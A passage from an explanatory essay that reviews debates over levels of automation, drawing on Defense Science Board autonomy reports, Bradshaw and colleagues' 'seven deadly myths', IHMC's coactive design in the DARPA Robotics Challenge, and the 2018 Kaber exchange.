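The Pentagon took up the framework more readily than the advice to abandon levels. In *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, Bornstein (2015) briefed industry on the department's autonomy research, which had a budget of $149 million that year. He listed the framework's three views among the Board's recommendations and made collaboration between people and machines one of four research areas. He left out the call to abandon levels and wrote of "different levels of authority, control, and collaboration" that a system should be able to move between as the situation changes. This is compatible with the 2012 argument, because such levels are temporary arrangements rather than ratings of a vehicle.

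A new panel wrote the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), which described autonomy as the result of delegating a decision within set boundaries. The study agreed that no machine or person is truly autonomous, citing a 2013 article in which Woods and three colleagues discussed the 2012 report. But it narrowed the 2012 definition, which had counted any capability that people delegated to a machine as autonomous. The study classed systems that follow fixed rules as automated, and it required an autonomous system to be able to put together and choose its own courses of action. Some of the proven capabilities that the 2012 task force wanted the services to use more might not qualify as autonomous under the newer definition.

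The 2016 panel sorted technology into four categories: sense, think or decide, act, and team. The first three cover much the same functions as the four stages of the 2000 model, and "team" adds cooperation with people and other machines. For each category, the panel listed what was already available, what was likely soon, and what might come later. The forecast is again organized largely by what machines can do, but it has no overall level for a vehicle to reach.

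Five years after the task force's advice, CNA (2017), a military research organization, listed the lack of a universally accepted framework among the gaps in the Pentagon's approach to autonomy. In *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, Yamada and Schaefer (2025) still saw no standard. Much like the task force, they described autonomy as layered and dependent on the mission. Both were executives at defense technology companies, so they had a commercial interest in the content of any standard, but their complaint is consistent with CNA's.

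The task force's wish for more autonomy has fared better. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a command for autonomous warfare in the fall of 2026, and that two months later a memo set deadlines for organizing it.

Levels have survived in the Pentagon's weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, issued a few months after the 2012 report. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says the directive works partly by defining different levels of autonomy. The directive separates semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, from autonomous ones, which can select and engage targets themselves once someone has activated them. The distinction depends on who makes one decision, the choice of target, so it is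 closer to the 1978 table than to the vehicle roadmaps that the task force criticized. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

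## Bradshaw and colleagues' 2013 "seven deadly myths" and their alternative

The Board's report prompted a broader attack on the idea of an autonomous machine. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues listed seven beliefs that they believed lead engineers to build machines that are hard to work with. Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Matthew Johnson worked at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a research institute in Pensacola. David Woods, the fourth author, contributed to all three critiques. The article is an essay in a magazine column that Hoffman and Bradshaw helped edit, and it reports no experiments.

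The seven myths, in simplified wording, are:

1. Autonomy is a single thing, and a machine has more or less of it.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning what to build.
3. Autonomy is a "widget", a part that engineers can add to a machine.
4. Autonomous systems are autonomous. (A home thermostat seems to be, until someone takes it to Antarctica.)
5. Fully autonomous machines will have no need to collaborate with people.
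6. More autonomous machines simply replace people or multiply what people can do.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

Bradshaw and colleagues relied heavily on quotations from the Defense Science Board for the third and fourth myths. They had more of their own to say about the two meanings of autonomy, levels of automation, and machines as substitutes for people.

### What a machine can do and what it may do

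"Autonomous" can describe a person who can live without help or a region that no outside government controls. Bradshaw and colleagues called the first quality self-sufficiency, which for a machine means what it can do unaided. They called the second self-directedness, which means what people allow it to do unsupervised. A drone that can work out a good detour around a storm is self-sufficient in that respect, even if it has to wait for approval before turning. Removing the approval step makes it more self-directed but no better at finding detours.

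They plotted the two qualities against each other, with a different problem in each corner of the chart.

| | The machine can do little unaided | The machine can do a lot unaided |
|---|---|---|
| People let it act freely | Over-trust | People don't understand what it is doing |
| People control it closely | Burden on the people | Under-reliance |

Their example of under-reliance is the early Mars rovers. NASA worried about the high cost of a failure, so it left some of the rovers' abilities partly unused and had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage them. But Bradshaw and colleagues did not estimate how often the rovers would have failed on their own, and since nobody could go and repair one, close control may have been worth the engineers' salaries.

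They described over-trust without giving an example, but Walter Huang's fatal Tesla crash may be one. If Tesla was right that Huang was not paying attention, he gave the car more freedom than its abilities justified. Officially, the car had no such freedom, because the driver had to supervise it constantly. So a machine's place on the vertical axis depends on what its users do, which may differ from what the manual tells them.

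Bradshaw and colleagues say designers should increase both qualities together, but this leads to the problem in the top right corner, which Woods called "strong silent automation". The machine is competent and free to act, but it doesn't tell anyone what it is doing or why. If a drone suddenly turns away from the valley it was watching, its operator may not know whether it is making a sensible early detour or malfunctioning.

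The distinction exposes a flaw in the ten-step scale from 1978, which mixes self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Levels 1 to 4 are closer to self-sufficiency, since the computer mainly takes on more of the work by finding options, suggesting one and then selecting one. From level 5 upward, the main change is that the human loses influence, and later information, which is closer to self-directedness.

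The two axes are still ordered scales, and they have no units. Bradshaw and colleagues gave no way to determine whether a particular drone has the right balance. They also had some trouble distinguishing self-sufficiency from self-direction. They grouped researchers who define autonomy as generating one's own goals with those who think of it as self-sufficiency, although choosing goals sounds much more like self-direction.

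### Seven objections to levels

Bradshaw and colleagues quoted the Board's reasons for abandoning levels, then added seven of their own. The right-hand column below gives an assessment of how broadly each of the seven applies.

| Objection | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Levels treat very different kinds of work as equivalent | Mainly a single scale for a whole system |
| Levels are not consistently in order | Any scale that mixes ability with permission |
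| Autonomy depends on the task, the goals and the context | Mainly a single rating for a whole system |
| Levels encourage oversimplified thinking | Possibly any scale, but this is an assertion without data |
| Levels don't address teamwork | Any ordered scale |
| Levels are not "human-centered" | Little, since it faults levels for omitting separate requirements |
| Levels give designers too little guidance | Any ordered scale |

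The objection about order is the most serious. Suppose one drone selects its own detours but waits for approval each time. Another can fly only the route its operator entered, but it flies unsupervised and reports nothing until it lands. The first drone is more capable but has less freedom than the second, and no further fact about them would settle which is at the higher level. Giving each function its own scale only partly helps, because a single function can also be high on one quality and low on the other. Still, the conditions in the experiments that Onnasch and her colleagues combined were similar enough to rank, and the ranking did track performance on average.

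The objections about different kinds of work and about context apply more strongly to the military roadmaps than to the 1978 table or the 2000 model, as do most of the Board's reasons.

Bradshaw and colleagues said, as an example of oversimplified thinking, that levels make simultaneous activity look sequential. Researchers could test this claim about how designers think by giving two groups of engineers the same brief and only one group the scale. Bradshaw and colleagues cited an earlier article in the same magazine rather than a test like this. Their complaint fits the four-stage model better than the ten levels, because the stages run in sequence.

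Bradshaw and colleagues' weakest objection is that levels of automation are not human-centered. They reasoned that if the levels were, nobody would have to restate that technology should be usable, understandable and observable. But no scale contains every requirement, and the 2000 model does include a step in which designers check the effects on the operator.

The remaining two objections, about teamwork and guidance, are correct as far as they go, because "level 6" gives a programmer very little help in deciding what to put on the operator's screen. But they matter only if another method gives more help.

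### Promised benefits and actual experience

The sixth myth is the substitution myth, which Dekker and Woods had attacked in 2002. The 2013 article adds a table that compares eight promised benefits of automation with experience, and credits the table to a 1997 handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings. Three of its rows read roughly as follows.

| Promise | Experience |
|---|---|
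| The machine takes over work and frees up the person | The person gets new mental work, often at the wrong time, and has to do more or do it faster |
| People need less knowledge | People need new knowledge and skills, and may lack the context to make decisions |
| People make fewer errors | People and machines fail to coordinate, and the machine obscures information that people need |

Bradshaw and colleagues called the right-hand column "empirical results" but gave no numbers, so the table shows what can go wrong but not how often.

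They explained the first row with what Woods and Erik Hollnagel called the law of stretched systems, the idea that organizations use any improvement to demand more work at a faster pace. The growth in drone patrols is a good example. The law may also explain why people in experiments tended to report a lower workload with more automation, since an experimenter keeps the task fixed, while a commander with spare capacity orders another patrol. But in that case the extra work comes from the commander's decision, and the additional patrols may well be worth it.

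Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues later took the argument to a wider audience in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (2018). They criticized the beliefs that automation reduces errors and the need for staff and training. These beliefs can make a weapon look cheaper than it will be.

In 2013, Bradshaw and colleagues expected that "for the foreseeable future" even the brightest machines would be limited in how generally they could reason and adapt. That is much less safe to assume now that general-purpose AI systems exist. Their point that automation changes people's work doesn't depend on this assumption, since a more capable machine also changes what its operator has to do.

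### Interdependence analysis

The 2013 article ended by asking for machines that can work interdependently with people, but left the method for a later column. The IHMC group had already begun to develop a method. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) criticized the existing approaches to human-machine cooperation, from function allocation to adjustable autonomy, for all using levels as their benchmark. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) set out a full alternative.

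They defined interdependence as the relationships that people and machines rely on to manage dependencies in shared work. Some dependencies are "hard", meaning one party cannot do the job without the other. A robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. Others are "soft", meaning help is optional but useful, such as a warning to watch one's step. Help can also create new dependencies. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around also needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

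To find these relationships, the designer breaks the job into small tasks and lists the knowledge, skills and abilities each requires. The designer then considers who could perform each task and who could help, and colors the cells of a table.

| Color | For the performer | For a possible helper |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable |
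| Orange | Has some of the ability but not enough | Has to help |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

If the performer and a helper are both yellow, for example, designers can add a way for the helper to step in. For each relationship they decide to support, designers identify what each party has to observe and predict, and how it can direct the other.

The group used the method in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the Pentagon's research agency for robots that could help after disasters. In the first phase, each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas. One job was to walk up to a hose, pick it up and attach it to a spigot.

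Before the robot could walk to the hose, its software had to plan where to put its feet. The robot couldn't recognize a hose, so the operator dragged a virtual one into place on the screen, and the software used its position to plan the steps. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017), the team's final report to its sponsor, describes the rest of the display. The relationship had three sets of requirements:

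- **Observable:** The operator had to see where the robot placed itself, the ground and the hose. The display showed a laser-scanned map of the terrain, and if the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose visibly moved away from the real one.
- **Predictable:** The operator had to know where the robot was about to step. The planned footsteps appeared on the map, in colors that indicated how dangerous they seemed.
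- **Directable:** The operator had to be able to change the plan. Dragging a ring at the end of the path changed where the robot would go or which way it would face, and dragging the virtual hose corrected its position. The operator made 34 such corrections to the hose in five runs.

However, the operator could do little to help the robot balance as it took the steps, because signals took at least half a second to reach it. The team therefore concluded from the analysis that the robot had to walk reliably on its own, and they put a lot of effort into its walking.

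On the 1978 scale, planning footsteps for a person to approve would be at about level 5. That rating is accurate, but a screen with only a "Walk?" button would get the same one. The scale doesn't rule out the map, the colors or the ring, but it wouldn't help a designer think of them.

Interdependence analysis differs from the methods it is meant to replace in its helper columns, but it begins much as they do. The performer columns are in effect a Fitts list for one robot and one job, and they go out of date as Fitts lists do. Johnson and colleagues decided against writing software to recognize the hose because "it would never be as reliable as the human", but a designer filling in the table today might disagree.

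The team also learned some of its lessons from failures. It tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. The robot couldn't check its own grip, and the recording gave the operator no chance to check it either. After many failures, the team let the operator step through the recording and see each movement in advance. Any failure still meant starting again with a new recording, so the team finally let the operator change, repeat or skip individual steps.

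In the competition, the robot ran 50 of these recordings over five attempts at the hose task, and half needed no intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time. Johnson and colleagues wrote that the table indicated what might go wrong with the original version, but the team still built that version first.

### What the competition results are worth

IHMC won the simulated phase in 2013 with 52 points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 34. Twenty-six teams had qualified. To encourage autonomy, DARPA limited how much data the teams could exchange with their robots, and IHMC accepted a penalty to keep its operator involved. Even so, it conserved more of its data allowance than five of the other eight teams in the published results.

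The later phases used physical robots. IHMC came second in the trials, with 20 of 32 points according to the preliminary results in WUWF's *IHMC places second international robotics challenge*. It came second again in the 2015 finals, completing all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds and winning $1 million.

These results show that a team using the method could build an excellent system, but not that the method was the reason. The teams also differed in walking software, operators and preparation. IHMC built practice courses harder than the ones it expected, with steeper hills, stickier mud and a heavier hose connector, and this alone could account for some of its lead. Johnson and colleagues called the competition an "excellent evaluation" of different approaches to design, but DARPA did not assign teams to approaches or hold anything else constant.

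The competition was not a controlled comparison, which would have given the same operators the same robot with two interfaces, one designed from a levels scale and the other from an interdependence table. Johnson and colleagues did cite their own 2012 experiment, but as evidence that design choices can affect performance, which defenders of levels also believe. They conceded that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without their method, and claimed only that the method was repeatable and provided reasonable criteria for judging a design.

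### The 2018 exchange

David Kaber's article and the replies to it appeared in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber defended levels as "handy" and as the best thing human factors researchers had to offer designers, and argued that designers should not give them up before they had a replacement.

Jamieson and Skraaning asked how useful a model could be if its predictions were poor. They also rejected the demand that critics offer a replacement, because critics can be right that a theory fails without having a better one. This is logically sound, but it doesn't help an engineer who must soon decide whether a drone may turn without an operator's approval.

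Their more practical point came from planning how crews would run highly automated nuclear plants. They had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that coordinated the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels of automation. Interdependence analysis can at least accommodate such questions, because its columns can represent individual crew members.

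According to Kaber's (2019) summary in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Wickens proposed changes to the trade-off model to account for discontinuities in how people respond to different levels of automation. One step up the scale may matter much more than another. An example could be the step from approving a drone's detour to only having a chance to stop it.

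Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness who had developed a levels scale with Kaber in 1999, later treated the level of automation as one factor among several in her model, alongside the design of the interface. *Situation awareness and the future of automation* presented the designer's choice as a grid, with a row for each function, such as object recognition or targeting, and levels from fully manual to fully autonomous. The level for a given task can change as needs change. The grid answers the objection to rating a whole vehicle and leaves room for much of what Bradshaw and colleagues wanted designers to consider. It doesn't answer the objection about order, because each row is still a single scale.

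Johnson and colleagues also contributed to the special issue. In the 2019 slides, Kaber recommended levels for the concept phase, when designers work out which divisions of work are feasible, and Johnson and colleagues' coactive design for the detailed design phase, when interdependence analysis helps designers check with prototypes whether the automation is a good team player. For the storm-dodging drone, a designer might first use the scale to compare asking for approval with allowing a veto, and later use the table to work out what the operator must see before the time for a veto runs out.

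This is a sensible compromise, though Kaber offered it as a recommendation, not a tested procedure. It is also a lot of work, with five methods listed for the concept phase alone. The drilling engineers had found a single list of levels unfit for their purpose, and they probably would not have wanted to apply four more methods.
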